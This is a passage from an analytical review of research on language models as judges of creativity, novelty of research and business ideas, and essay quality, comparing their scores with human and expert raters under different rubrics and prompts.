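The human raters did not agree very closely with one another. Their intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between ideas, was 0.45 for a single rater and 0.71 for the average of three. By the reasoning Uto applied to essays, one more rater of the same quality would correlate with that average at about 0.57 (the square root of 0.45 × 0.71), and a rater with no random error would reach about 0.84. GPT-4.1 mini's correlation of 0.5 was therefore nearly as high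 as an extra human rater's, but far below that of a rater with no random error.

The models that treated more standards as important also agreed more closely with human raters. Lyu and colleagues take this as a sign that broader standards produce better ratings. They may be right, but they compared only six models, and GPT-4.1 mini could be a better rater than Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for many other reasons.

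The last experiment by Lyu and colleagues is stronger evidence because it changed the information raters received. They wrote plain descriptions of 15 products from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, and five sentences of context for each product, covering brand prestige, mass-market positioning, fashionability, social approval and credibility. Each of 1,195 people rated one product, based on either the plain description alone or the description with one of these sentences added. The models rated every version.

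The extra sentence raised human ratings by an average of 0.18 points on the seven-point scale and model ratings by 0.01. The change was not statistically significant for any of the six models. People responded most to fashionability (0.33 points) and brand prestige (0.29). People and models did not detectably differ in their responses to social approval and credibility.

The effect on human raters is small, and it may be even smaller among ordinary readers. Lyu and colleagues recruited 1,500 people and excluded 305 for failing an attention check, which required anyone given a sentence of context to identify that sentence. This removed people who had overlooked the sentence and whose ratings were therefore unlikely to be affected by it.

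It's also not clear that the models did anything wrong, because the word "creative" alone doesn't specify whether qualities like fashionability or prestige should count. A shop deciding what to stock may want to reward fashionability. Someone screening research proposals, a task where Lyu and colleagues suggest models could be useful, would probably want the applicant's prestige ignored.

### Unusual uses for a shoe

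Many creativity researchers use a much simpler test, the alternate uses task, which goes back to the psychologist J. P. Guilford in the 1960s. People get a few minutes to list as many unusual uses as they can for a common object such as a brick or a fork. Researchers can count the ideas (fluency) and the different kinds of idea (flexibility), measure how detailed the ideas are (elaboration), and have raters score their originality.

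Raters on these tasks usually have some written guidance. Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality*, list the three qualities that raters consider: uncommonness, remoteness from everyday ideas, and cleverness. Uncommonness means how rare an idea is within the sample of responses. Someone who has read a thousand uses for a fork knows how many people suggested a back scratcher, but a model that receives only one answer has to estimate this from general knowledge.

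Domanti and colleagues used 4,813 ideas for a shoe and a fork, all in Italian. Of these, 1,265 came from 81 psychology students and 3,548 from GPT-4o in 81 separate chats. Two intensively trained students scored every idea from 1 to 5 without knowing which came from a machine. GPT-4o then scored the ideas with the same instructions, but on a scale from 10 to 50, which Domanti and colleagues converted to 1 to 5. They also tested OCSAI and CLAUS, two scoring systems trained on human ratings of such ideas, so only GPT-4o's scores are zero-shot.

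The human raters gave 94% of the ideas a 2 and gave only 19 ideas a 4 or more. GPT-4o used the whole scale, and no single score made up more than 20% of its ratings. OCSAI gave 60% of the ideas a 3, while CLAUS's scores fell in a narrow band. The human scores varied so little that no other rater's scores could be expected to correlate with them very well. OCSAI's correlation with the human scores was only 0.28 overall, although it was 0.59 on the students' ideas alone.

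The table gives the average scores. For each rater, Domanti and colleagues used that rater's own scores to split the students into a more original and a less original half, so the two halves were bound to differ. The useful comparison is with GPT-4o's ideas.

| Rater and text scored | GPT-4o's ideas | Less original students | More original students |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human raters, full response | 1.99 | 1.96 | 2.11 |
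| GPT-4o, full response | 3.49 | 2.37 | 3.07 |
| GPT-4o, core idea only | 2.06 | 2.04 | 2.78 |
| OCSAI, full response | 2.87 | 2.62 | 2.70 |
| OCSAI, core idea only | 2.77 | 2.46 | 2.80 |
| CLAUS, full response | 3.31 | 2.96 | 3.09 |
| CLAUS, core idea only | 3.02 | 2.95 | 3.10 |

The human raters scored GPT-4o's ideas between those of the two student groups, while all three automated systems scored them above both. The systems' higher scores may reflect a bias toward machine-written ideas, but they may also reflect the greater detail that GPT-4o's responses tended to contain. Domanti and colleagues therefore cut each response down to its core idea. In an example they take from earlier research, the core idea is a "portable Zen garden", and the details are filling a shoe with sand and making a tiny rake from toothpicks.

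Without the detail, GPT-4o's average score for its own ideas fell by 1.43 points, to about the level of the less original students' ideas. Its scores for the students' ideas fell by only about 0.3. GPT-4o had evidently scored its own ideas higher mostly because they were more elaborate.

Domanti and colleagues conclude that the preference for machine-written ideas reversed for all three systems, though only marginally for OCSAI. But this compares GPT-4o's ideas with those of only the more original half of the students. When all the students are included, the order clearly reverses only with GPT-4o as the rater. OCSAI scored GPT-4o's ideas almost as high as those of the more original half, and so higher than those of the students as a whole.

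GPT-4o seems not to have followed the instructions, because elaboration is measured separately in this task and is not one of the three qualities that make up originality. The toothpick rake might make the idea cleverer, though. Domanti and colleagues did not ask the human raters to score the shortened ideas, so their experiment can't show whether people also give credit for detail.

A newer model came closer to human raters on originality, although the ideas and raters were different. In *Breaking Homogeneity*, Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3.6-27B to score machine-written ideas, and checked its scoring against two people's existing ratings of 139 human responses to the task. The model's instructions followed those of the human raters, treating originality as departure from typical use, surprise as unexpectedness, and utility as usefulness and feasibility. Each cell gives the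 QWK followed by Spearman's correlation.

| Criterion | Model and first rater | Model and second rater | Two human raters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Originality | 0.45 / 0.55 | 0.57 / 0.60 | 0.61 / 0.67 |
| Surprise | 0.42 / 0.50 | 0.49 / 0.57 | 0.76 / 0.84 |
| Utility | 0.34 / 0.51 | 0.41 / 0.60 | 0.70 / 0.75 |

Moon and colleagues write that the model reached 95% of the correlation between the two human raters on originality. That figure is a bit generous because they compared the model with the raters' average, which is less noisy than individual ratings. The model reached about 86% when compared with the raters individually. It did considerably worse on surprise and utility, even though the raters agreed more closely on those criteria than on originality.

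The same model did much worse when it rated the quality of 750 answers to open-ended requests, judging how well each answer was executed and how well it fitted the request. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.16 with the average of about 25 human raters, and they were 0.69 points higher on a five-point scale. The correlation between the two halves of the human panel was 0.62. Agreement with humans on the originality of uses for a fork is evidently a poor guide to how a model will do with a broader criterion.

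### What scored examples add

Laverghetta and colleagues tested how much a few anchor examples help. They used students' solutions to science and engineering problems, such as how to increase the use of renewable energy. At least three raters with engineering training had scored each solution for originality, and their combined scores served as the reference.

The prompt's instructions were to score originality from 1 (very unoriginal) to 5 (very original), then to score uncommonness, remoteness and cleverness separately. It defined uncommon solutions as rare, remote solutions as far from everyday ideas, and clever solutions as showing insight and wit. It didn't explain how to combine these qualities into originality, but it included warnings that a unique solution might be merely strange and that a common solution could score well on cleverness if it was presented cleverly.

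With only these instructions, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini reached correlations of 0.60 and 0.67 with the reference scores. When Laverghetta and colleagues added three solutions to the same problem, with scores of 1, 3 and 5, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.76. Shifting all the scores up or down by the same amount would not change a correlation, so the examples must have done more than that. They may have shown the models how strict the experts were on each problem, or what the experts counted as original.

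The same examples hardly helped people. Laverghetta and colleagues gave the same task to participants with science or engineering degrees, whose ratings had a correlation with the reference scores of 0.44 without examples and 0.47 with them. Both models did better than these participants even without examples. But each participant rated only 15 solutions and so had little practice, and most were probably less used to scoring such work than the raters who supplied the reference scores.

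Closer agreement with the experts did not mean that the models applied the definitions better. People's scores for the three qualities correlated at 0.45 to 0.67 with originality and with each other, so people treated the qualities as related but different. The models separated the qualities less, and the examples made this worse. Some of the correlations with originality rose to about 0.99, which makes the separate scores nearly redundant. The scoring order may have contributed, because the models scored originality before the qualities that were supposed to make it up.

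### The same rubric for experts, students and GPT-4

In an earlier experiment, reported in *AI-Augmented Brainwriting* (2024), Shaer, Cooper and colleagues gave people and a model a full rubric with level descriptions. They collected 148 ideas from an interaction design class, where students proposed devices for people who work or study on the move, sometimes with help from GPT-3. The students used brainwriting, a form of brainstorming in which people write down their ideas before discussing them. Three experts, six students from outside the class and GPT-4 then scored each idea from 1 to 5 for relevance, innovation and insightfulness.

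All of them received the same definitions and the same description of each score. Innovation, for example, meant how original and creative an idea is and how far it breaks away from existing solutions. To write these definitions, Shaer and colleagues had three experts rate a few ideas and discuss their disagreements. The researchers then asked GPT-4 to score some ideas and explain its scores, and used words from its explanations to refine the text. They repeated this about three times for each scale. The rubric therefore used some of GPT-4's own words, which might be expected to help it.

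GPT-4's total scores correlated at 0.56 with the experts' and 0.55 with the students', nearly as high as the 0.60 correlation between the experts and students. But GPT-4 scored much more generously than the experts, averaging 3.72 for innovation, compared with 2.79 for the experts and 3.11 for the students. The raters clearly interpreted the scores differently, even though they all had the same description of each one.

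One of the ideas was a sleep mask for commuters that changes temperature during the journey and vibrates before the wearer's stop. For innovation, the experts gave it an average of 2.00, the students 3.83 and GPT-4 4.93. The experts may have scored it lower because they knew of similar devices, since the criterion compares an idea with existing solutions. The rubric did not list those solutions, so each rater had to supply their own examples.

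GPT-4 seemed better at spotting weak ideas than at picking the best ones, though this is based on very few ideas. Three of the experts' four lowest-ranked ideas were in GPT-4's bottom six, while only one of their top four was near the top of its list. When Shaer and colleagues repeated the rating 29 times, GPT-4 often gave the same idea different scores. Fleiss' kappa, which measures exact agreement among several raters beyond chance, was between 0.40 and 0.49 for the three criteria, which Shaer and colleagues call consistent. The correlations above use the average of all the runs, so a single run would probably agree less well with the experts.

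### Stories

The results for stories were initially much worse. In *Art or Artifice?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023) worked with eight creative writing experts to devise 14 yes-or-no tests of a story's creativity. They grouped the tests under fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration, the four dimensions of an established test of creative thinking. Ten other experts applied the tests to 48 stories, with three experts judging each story. Professionals wrote 12 of the stories, and ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 wrote the rest.

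The experts often disagreed about individual tests (Fleiss' kappa of 0.41) but agreed fairly well on how creative a story was overall (their totals correlated at 0.69). Chakrabarty and colleagues then expanded each test into a detailed prompt and gave it to three language models, whose answers had close to zero correlation with the experts'. Breaking creativity down into 14 explicit questions gave the experts a workable standard, but it was evidently not enough for models of that period to judge stories as the experts did.

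Later work found that models could tell creative stories from uncreative ones to some extent, but not reliably. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, had models score plot synopses from 1 to 5 for background, logic, development and originality. Synopses by people averaged 2.69 (standard deviation 0.76) and those by language models averaged 2.02 (standard deviation 0.55), so the two groups overlapped considerably. If the scores were normally distributed, a randomly chosen human synopsis would score higher than a randomly chosen machine one about three times in four.

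This is also a much easier test than matching an expert's score for each story. Lu and colleagues labelled all the human synopses creative and all the machine ones uncreative, based on earlier evidence that the machine plots were less varied and had worse pacing. A model could therefore do well by recognising machine writing without judging creativity. The averages also come from the prompt and model settings that worked best, so a typical user might see a smaller difference.

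The difference was smaller for practical problems, where the task was to use everyday objects in ways they were not designed for. Unconventional solutions averaged 3.02 and conventional ones 2.60, with standard deviations of about 1, even though unconventionality was one of the three criteria in the prompt. Lu and colleagues had reworded the solutions to give both groups a similar style, which made them harder to tell apart by the writing alone.

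They also found that small changes to the prompt could change the models' judgments. When the same model judged the same item three times, its judgments were consistent only 40% of the time. Averaging several runs would reduce this random variation but would not remove the effect of the prompt's wording.

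## Agreement with experts on research and business ideas

In the answers Lyu and colleagues got from language models, novelty was central to creativity. But novelty is harder to recognise in a research idea than in a use for a shoe. A research idea is new only if nobody has published it, so the rater has to know the field. Rating business ideas also requires specialist knowledge, such as whether a technology would work and who would pay for it.

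### A novelty rubric for research ideas

Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, built a test called RINoBench from papers submitted to the 2022 and 2023 editions of ICLR, a machine learning conference. It contains 1,381 research ideas, each with a human score from 1 to 5 and the titles and abstracts of about 25 related papers. The model receives an idea, its related papers and a rubric, and returns a score with a short justification. In shortened form, the rubric is:

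| Score | Level description |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Not novel; all aspects exist in prior work |
| 2 | Marginally novel; a minor variation of existing work |
| 3 | Somewhat novel; known aspects, perhaps combined in new ways, used in new contexts or slightly updated |
| 4 | Novel; has new aspects that existing work lacks |
| 5 | Highly novel; absent from existing work and may open new research directions |

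The human scores come from peer review, in which about three reviewers rated each paper on ICLR's own scales for technical and empirical "novelty and significance". Schopf and Färber dropped every paper whose ratings differed by more than a point, which left 3,535 of 6,410. They averaged each remaining paper's ratings and divided the averages into five intervals, one for each level. A language model then condensed each paper into a problem, an aim and an approach, and further quality checks reduced the set to its final size.

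So the reviewers never applied the five level descriptions. They also rated significance, which the descriptions barely cover, and they had read the whole paper. RINoBench therefore mainly tests how well a model reproduces reviewers' judgments, not how well it follows the rubric.

Schopf and Färber measure success with F1, calculated separately for each level and multiplied by 100 to give a score from 0 to 100. F1 is twice the number of ideas the model correctly placed at a level, divided by the number it placed there plus the number that belong there. Their main result is the average over the five levels, so the 15 test ideas at level 1 count as much as the 87 at level 3. Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026) later gave six newer models the same test in *Think-Probe-Respond*. The table combines both sets of results, and the newer models start at Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last two rows follow from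 the number of test ideas at each level (15, 60, 87, 81 and 34).

| Rater | F1, level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Average F1 | Mean error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 0 | 26.2 | 41.3 | 5.4 | 14.6 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 0 | 2.2 | 45.0 | 0 | 9.5 | 1.04 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0 | 0 | 17.1 | 42.7 | 5.1 | 13.0 | 1.01 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0 | 3.0 | 30.1 | 40.7 | 0 | 14.6 | 0.96 |
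| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 0 | 16.1 | 45.6 | 0 | 12.3 | 0.99 |
| o3 | 0 | 5.6 | 35.6 | 39.7 | 0 | 16.2 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 16.7 | 32.2 | 37.3 | 0 | 17.2 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 6.3 | 28.8 | 42.9 | 0 | 15.6 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9.8 | 30.9 | 35.8 | 0 | 9.8 | 15.3 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 14.6 | 43.2 | 19.5 | 0 | 15.5 | 0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 | 12.1 | 41.6 | 31.9 | 0 | 17.1 | 0.8 |
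| GPT-5 mini | 0 | 5.1 | 40.8 | 34.9 | 0 | 16.2 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 3.0 | 48.3 | 24.3 | 0 | 15.1 | 0.8 |
| Random level | 8.5 | 20.8 | 24.4 | 23.8 | 15.2 | 18.5 | 1.44 |
| Always 3 | 0 | 0 | 47.8 | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 0.86 |

Picking a level at random would give a higher average F1 than any of the models achieved, partly because average F1 drops sharply when a rater never uses some of the levels. On mean error, the average distance from the human score, all the models did much better than random, but most did worse than a rater that gives every idea a 3. Schopf and Färber call errors of about one point relatively low, which seems generous on a five-point scale when so many of the ideas are near the middle. Neither measure shows how well the models ranked the ideas, and neither study reports a correlation, so some of the models may have ranked them better than these figures suggest.

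The F1 values also show that all but one of the models failed to identify any ideas at level 1, and most identified none at level 5. The exception at level 1 is Gemini 3 Pro, but its row may contain a mistake, because its five values average 17.3, not the published average of 15.3. Llama 3.3 probably gave nearly every idea a 4, since always giving a 4 would produce an F1 of 45.3 at that level and a mean error of 1.03.

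Any imperfect rater will tend to score the best ideas too low and the worst too high, as the essay results showed. But that tendency alone would not produce zeros, because even a rater choosing levels at random would correctly identify about seven of the 34 ideas at level 5.

### Similar reasons, different levels

The models' justifications looked much better than their scores. Schopf and Färber used GPT-4.1 to compare the texts, and by its count GPT-5's justifications included 90% of the human arguments about what was already known and 86% of those about what was new. These figures somewhat overstate how well the models did. GPT-5 gave many arguments that the human justifications lacked, and a long list is more likely to include the reviewers' points. A language model had also produced the "human" justifications by merging the reviewers' comments into one text. Finally, Schopf and Färber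 kept an idea only if another check could trace every argument to the idea or the related papers, and the models received all of this material.

Even so, the gap between reasons and scores is plausible. The reasons list what is old and what is new in an idea, while the score depends on how much the new part counts, which the rubric does not specify.

One idea that Schopf and colleagues discuss is to train neural networks to learn Green's functions, which are used to solve differential equations. The human score was 1, on the grounds that the approach was known and the contribution incremental. Claude Opus 4.5 also described the core components as well established, but called their combination "somewhat novel" and gave the idea a 3. Another idea linked disagreement among a group of models to how well they handle new data. The human score was 5. Claude pointed out that earlier work had not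 made this link explicit, but described the idea as building incrementally on known concepts and gave it a 4.

It's hard to say from the rubric alone that Claude was wrong. Most research combines known things in some new way, which fits level 3. But a rater who thinks the combination is trivial could give it a 2 or even a 1, and a rater who thinks it's important enough to count as a new aspect could give it a 4. Reviewers learn where to draw these lines by reading and discussing other papers in their field.

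### Trying to get the models away from the middle

Schopf and colleagues believe that the models know more about an idea's novelty than their scores show. Their remedy has three steps:

1. The model reads the level descriptions without the numbers and reasons about the idea in writing.
2. At the end of the reasoning, a small statistical classifier predicts the level from the model's hidden state, which is the set of numbers the model has computed internally at that point.
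3. The program adds the description of the predicted level to the text, and the model writes a justification for it.

The classifier needs training on human scores, for which Schopf and colleagues used 1,104 ideas from RINoBench, so this is no longer zero-shot rating.

Across nine open models, the remedy gave an average F1 between 20.0 and 25.2. On average, this was 22% better than the best of the alternatives, which included giving the model scored examples and training the model itself. Some models now recognised ideas at both ends of the scale, such as Gemma 3 27B, which had an F1 of 18.2 at level 1 and 25.4 at level 5. The three Qwen3 models still identified no ideas at level 1.

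The remedy did not reduce the mean error, which was between 1.0 and 1.1 with it and between 0.9 and 1.0 with the plain prompt. Schopf and colleagues rightly argue that a model can lower its mean error by giving scores near the middle of the scale, but a user may still care more about avoiding large errors than about whether the model uses every level.

The results also give only weak support to the idea that the models had reached a better judgment and failed to express it. The classifier learned from human scores, including how often each level occurs. It also did nearly as well without the reasoning. Its average F1 across the nine models was 20.0 when it used the hidden state at the first token of the reasoning, compared with 22.3 at the last token. Much of the useful information seems to be present once the model has read the prompt, and the classifier needed human scores to turn it into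 a level.

### Choosing between two ideas

Comparing two ideas avoids having to decide where one level ends and the next begins. Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, made the choice easier still by using ideas from opposite extremes. They took 154 ideas from accepted ICLR 2026 papers that had some of the highest ratings in their areas and whose reviewers had mostly praised the originality and never disputed it. Another 145 came from rejected papers with some of the lowest ratings and the opposite comments about originality.

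For a second set of pairs, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 154 ideas, giving it only the name of a research area. They assumed that each of these ideas was less novel than the human idea paired with it. A computer science professor checked 30 pairs without knowing which ideas were machine-written, and picked the human idea every time. The strongest model judge had been wrong on 25 of those pairs.

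Six Claude and GPT models judged the pairs and also classified each idea on its own as novel or not novel. The standard prompt defined novelty and warned against giving credit for haphazard combinations of known methods, but had no level descriptions. Sternlicht and colleagues then separately varied the prompt, the presence of related papers, the amount of reasoning, the format of the ideas, and the number of answers combined into a verdict.

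The prompt could change the results substantially. With the standard prompt, GPT-5.4 picked the human idea in 77.9% of the pairs with a machine-written idea. Sternlicht and colleagues also tried a shorter prompt, in which they told the model that conference reviewers had judged one idea novel and the other not, and asked it to identify the novel one. This raised the figure to 93.5%. When they removed the sentence about reviewers and just asked which idea was novel, the figure fell to 40.9%. The verdicts from these two shorter prompts differed on 55.8% of the pairs. Ties count as failures here, but they explain little of the drop, since the figures with half credit for ties are 94.8% and 45.8%.

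Mentioning the reviewers may have turned the task from judging novelty into predicting what people had said about it, but that can't be the whole explanation. A third prompt also mentioned reviewers but asked which idea they had judged "more novel", and GPT-5.4 scored only 62.7% with half credit for ties.

The effect of a prompt change also depended on the model and the ideas. On pairs of human-written ideas, removing the sentence about reviewers changed GPT-5.4's accuracy by about 7 points and Claude Opus 4.6's by 21. When the models judged human ideas one at a time, deleting the standard prompt's warnings lowered Opus 4.6's F1, averaged over the two possible answers, from 80.5 to 73.9, but raised GPT-5.4's from 66.6 to 76.6.

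Such changes could easily alter a study's conclusion. Sternlicht and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compare its own ideas with those of the stronger Claude Opus 4.5. Sonnet preferred the Opus ideas in 38.3% of pairs with the standard prompt and in 66.9% with the prompt that said reviewers had judged one idea novel. No one knows which set was actually more novel.

*Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared models with a larger group of experts. In it, 105 computer science researchers made over 6,000 comparisons between machine-written proposals based on the same background papers. They judged novelty, feasibility, significance and specificity, and said which idea they would rather invest their own time in. This last choice served as the measure of overall quality, and each expert decided how much the other qualities should count towards it.

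Fourteen models then answered nearly the same questions. Ties between the experts' choices earn half credit, so random guessing gets between 50.6% and 51.9%, depending on the criterion.

| Criterion | Guessing | Lowest model | Highest model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall quality | 50.6% | 59.5% | 72.6% |
| Novelty | 51.3% | 60.0% | 68.5% |
| Feasibility | 51.7% | 54.9% | 64.6% |
| Significance | 51.9% | 56.3% | 65.7% |
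| Specificity | 51.1% | 58.8% | 69.3% |

Gemini 3 Pro did best on every criterion except specificity, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 was ahead. Feasibility was the hardest criterion, and Chen and colleagues suggest that models have trouble spotting proposals that sound plausible but have weak methods. The models may also have had less information than the experts, who could consult the background papers. The published prompt for the models has a place for each proposal but none for the papers.

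It is unclear how the models compare with another expert. Chen and colleagues report that two experts agreed on overall quality 56.8% of the time, less often than any model agreed with the experts. But they also report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61, which, with so few ties, should mean that experts agreed on roughly 80% of the pairs. The best model is either well ahead of a typical expert or somewhat behind, depending on which figure is right.

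### Business ideas

*Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024), an early study of business plans, compared language models' evaluations with those of venture capital and angel investors at a startup competition. The models' evaluations correlated positively with the investors', and Csaszar and colleagues concluded that models could evaluate strategies about as well as investors. A positive correlation alone does not establish this, because it can be weak and does not measure differences in strictness.

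*Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at the experts themselves. The researchers collected about 3,100 expert scores for some 300 product ideas that AI systems had generated from patents in computer science, language technology and materials chemistry. The experts had at least five years of professional experience in the field. The rubric described four or five levels for each of six criteria.

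On several criteria, the experts' agreement with each other was no better than chance. The first two columns of figures below give Krippendorff's alpha among the experts in two of the fields. The last two give alpha between GPT-5 mini and the individual expert whose score it was trying to predict, when the examples in the prompt were scored by other experts (the pooled judge) or by that same expert (the personal judge).

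| Criterion | Experts, language technology | Experts, materials chemistry | Pooled judge | Personal judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specificity | 0.06 | 0.04 | −0.08 | 0.08 |
| Technical validity | −0.03 | −0.28 | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| Innovativeness | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Competitive advantage | −0.08 | −0.02 | −0.03 | −0.12 |
| Need validity | −0.23 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| Market size | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.26 |

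The personal judge did much better on need validity and market size. The experts' average scores varied a great deal on these two criteria, so part of the advantage probably came from learning how strict each expert was. Four Qwen3 models, given up to nine examples, showed the same pattern on most criteria. With the rubric alone, their agreement with the experts was near zero on many criteria.

Strictness does not fully explain the personal judge's closer agreement with the expert. Hirota and colleagues also checked whether a judge and an expert placed the same ideas in the upper part of their rankings, which doesn't depend on how strict either one is. The personal judge matched the expert better on five of the six criteria, all except innovativeness. The model evidently learned something from the examples about which ideas the expert liked.

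One idea was to apply a patented method for customising software screens to electronic medical records, so that different staff would see different screens. The expert gave it a 2 for innovativeness. The personal judge also gave it a 2, calling it a known use that nobody had fully explored in clinical work. The pooled judge gave it a 4, calling it plausible but not obvious.

The rubric's wording makes this sort of disagreement likely. It describes a 3 for innovativeness as "A use case I hadn't thought of, but not particularly exciting." Whether an expert had thought of a use case depends on what that expert has seen before, so two experts can follow the rubric correctly and still give different scores. A model given only the rubric has no information about whose experience to use.

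Hirota and colleagues conclude that averaging experts can hide real differences in standards, and that it may be better to model each expert separately. But they tested the pooled judge only against individual experts, whose own scores it wasn't given. A company that wants to predict its panel's average score would need a different test, and a pooled judge might do better on that one. A judge given one expert's scores was better at predicting that expert, but this doesn't show that its judgments are better in any other sense.

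### Whether the model, missing knowledge or expert disagreement is to blame

Disagreement among experts is enough to explain much of the models' poor agreement with them on the business ideas. If two experts' scores for technical validity are unrelated, no single set of scores can match both. A better model would not solve this, although it might predict each expert better after seeing more of that expert's scores.

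Disagreement between reviewers is a less convincing explanation for the results on research ideas. Schopf and Färber had already removed papers on which reviewers differed by more than a point, and Sternlicht and colleagues used only ideas whose reviewers did not contradict one another on novelty. Small differences between reviewers could still move a RINoBench idea to a neighbouring level, but they can hardly explain why most models never correctly identified an idea rated 5.

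Missing knowledge seems to contribute, though giving the models more papers did not help much. When Sternlicht and colleagues added five related abstracts to the prompt for single human ideas, the F1 of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 rose by about six points, but Opus 4.6, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did not clearly improve. They also let a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, search for papers without limit. Its F1 on the set with machine-written ideas was 78, 11 points below Opus 4.6 with five abstracts.

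The abstracts sometimes made the judgments worse. Sternlicht and colleagues read ten cases in which GPT-5.4 had been right without the abstracts but wrong with them. In some, it found each part of an idea in a different paper and dismissed the whole as a simple combination, even though reviewers had praised the combination. In others, it had correctly identified a machine-written idea as a mix of familiar methods, but reversed its judgment because none of the five papers described exactly that mix. Its instructions were to judge novelty in relation to the papers provided, so it may have been following those instructions too literally.

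The models could still have lacked knowledge that the reviewers had. Sternlicht and colleagues excluded papers from roughly the six months before the conference deadline, to avoid giving the model the paper it was judging. Reviewers may have known some of that recent work. Missing details of the ideas were probably a smaller problem, because an annotator who read 47 of the reviewers' comments on novelty found only one about something the abstract didn't mention.

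The changes in verdict between prompts are the clearest evidence of a problem with the models. More than half of GPT-5.4's verdicts depended on a sentence in the prompt that contained no information about either idea, even though the two ideas, the model's knowledge and the experts' opinions stayed the same.

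## Experiments that vary how much of the rubric the model sees

A language model can score an essay without a rubric because it has already learned a lot about what people consider good writing. To find out what a rubric adds, researchers have the same model score the same essays several times, changing only how much of the rubric the prompt includes. They compare each set of scores with the same human scores. If agreement stays the same, the rubric has added nothing useful to what the model had already learned about quality.

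This could happen because the model ignored the rubric or because it was already applying a similar standard. Lower agreement does not necessarily mean that the model is following the rubric less closely.

### A full rubric, a short one or none

In *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring*, Yoshida (2025) used 12,100 essays from the TOEFL English test. Experts had scored the essays with a five-point rubric, but the public collection gives only a low, medium or high rating for each. Four models scored every essay under three conditions: with the official 375-word rubric, with a 78-word summary of it, and with only an instruction to use a scale from 0 to 5. Yoshida counted model scores below 3 as low, 3 as medium and above 3 as high.

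Scores from Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B agreed more closely with the experts' scores when the models had a rubric. But the full rubric and the summary gave nearly the same results, with QWK values less than 0.01 apart. Gemini 1.5 Flash did best with no rubric and worst with the full one.

Gemini gave higher scores as the rubric became more detailed, which could explain the drop by itself. With a fixed cut-off at 3, higher scores put many essays in too high a category even if the model still ranks them in the same order. Yoshida suggests that Gemini may have handled the longer prompt badly, as some models do, but even the full prompt averaged only about 1,000 tokens, including the essay.

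The prompt wording may also have affected the comparison with no rubric. Yoshida's published template includes instructions to base the rating on "the rubric below" and to refer to sample ratings by experts, but none of the three prompts contained sample ratings, and one contained no rubric. If all three used the same wording, the other models may have done worse without a rubric partly because the instructions were confusing.

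### Criterion names or full level descriptions

Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, ran a similar experiment on three essay collections. ASAP 2.0 has 24,728 essays by American school students, each with one overall score from 1 to 6. The 6,482 ELLIPSE essays are scored from 1 to 5 on each of six criteria, and the 8,487 DREsS essays are scored from 1 to 5 on each of three. The short prompt gave only the scale and, for ELLIPSE and DREsS, the names of the criteria. The long prompt added the full description of each score level, which for ELLIPSE meant a paragraph for each of the five levels of each criterion.

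Each cell gives the QWK followed by the offset, averaged over the criteria where there are several.

| Model | ASAP 2.0, short | ASAP 2.0, full | ELLIPSE, short | ELLIPSE, full | DREsS, short | DREsS, full |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.373 / −0.66 | 0.463 / −0.44 | 0.184 / −1.04 | 0.173 / −1.16 | 0.267 / −0.64 | 0.216 / −0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.533 / −0.39 | 0.601 / −0.05 | 0.321 / −0.66 | 0.235 / −0.83 | 0.414 / −0.19 | 0.394 / −0.34 |
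| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.496 / −0.62 | 0.592 / −0.34 | 0.201 / −1.06 | 0.214 / −1.04 | 0.371 / −0.39 | 0.342 / −0.60 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.137 / −1.45 | 0.261 / −1.11 | 0.078 / −1.39 | 0.078 / −1.27 | 0.123 / −1.11 | 0.100 / −1.29 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.117 / −1.47 | 0.299 / −0.68 | 0.070 / −1.57 | 0.100 / −1.49 | 0.091 / −1.33 | 0.074 / −1.49 |

The full rubric helped every model on ASAP 2.0 but made every model slightly worse on DREsS. The ELLIPSE results are mixed. With the full rubric, Llama 3.1 70B did clearly worse and the 8B model slightly worse, while Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-OSS-120B did slightly better and GPT-OSS-20B stayed the same. Kucia and colleagues nonetheless conclude that short prompts generally work better for analytic scoring.

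Exact agreement between Llama 3.1 70B and the human scores on ASAP 2.0 rose from 17% with the short prompt to 47%, which looks like a much larger improvement than the change in QWK. Part of the gain may have come from switching to whole-number scores, because the model had probably been giving fractional ones with the short prompt, which called for whole numbers. If all its scores had been whole numbers, every mismatch would have been off by at least one point, and with only 17% exact matches the average error would have been at least 0.83 points. It was 0.73.

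### Strictness and ranking

The full rubric seems to have changed Llama 3.1 70B's strictness much more than its ranking of the essays. Kucia and colleagues published the offset and spread of its scores for every criterion, so one can estimate the correlation from each QWK by inverting Uto's approximation. The estimates are rough because the published figures average over two parts of each collection.

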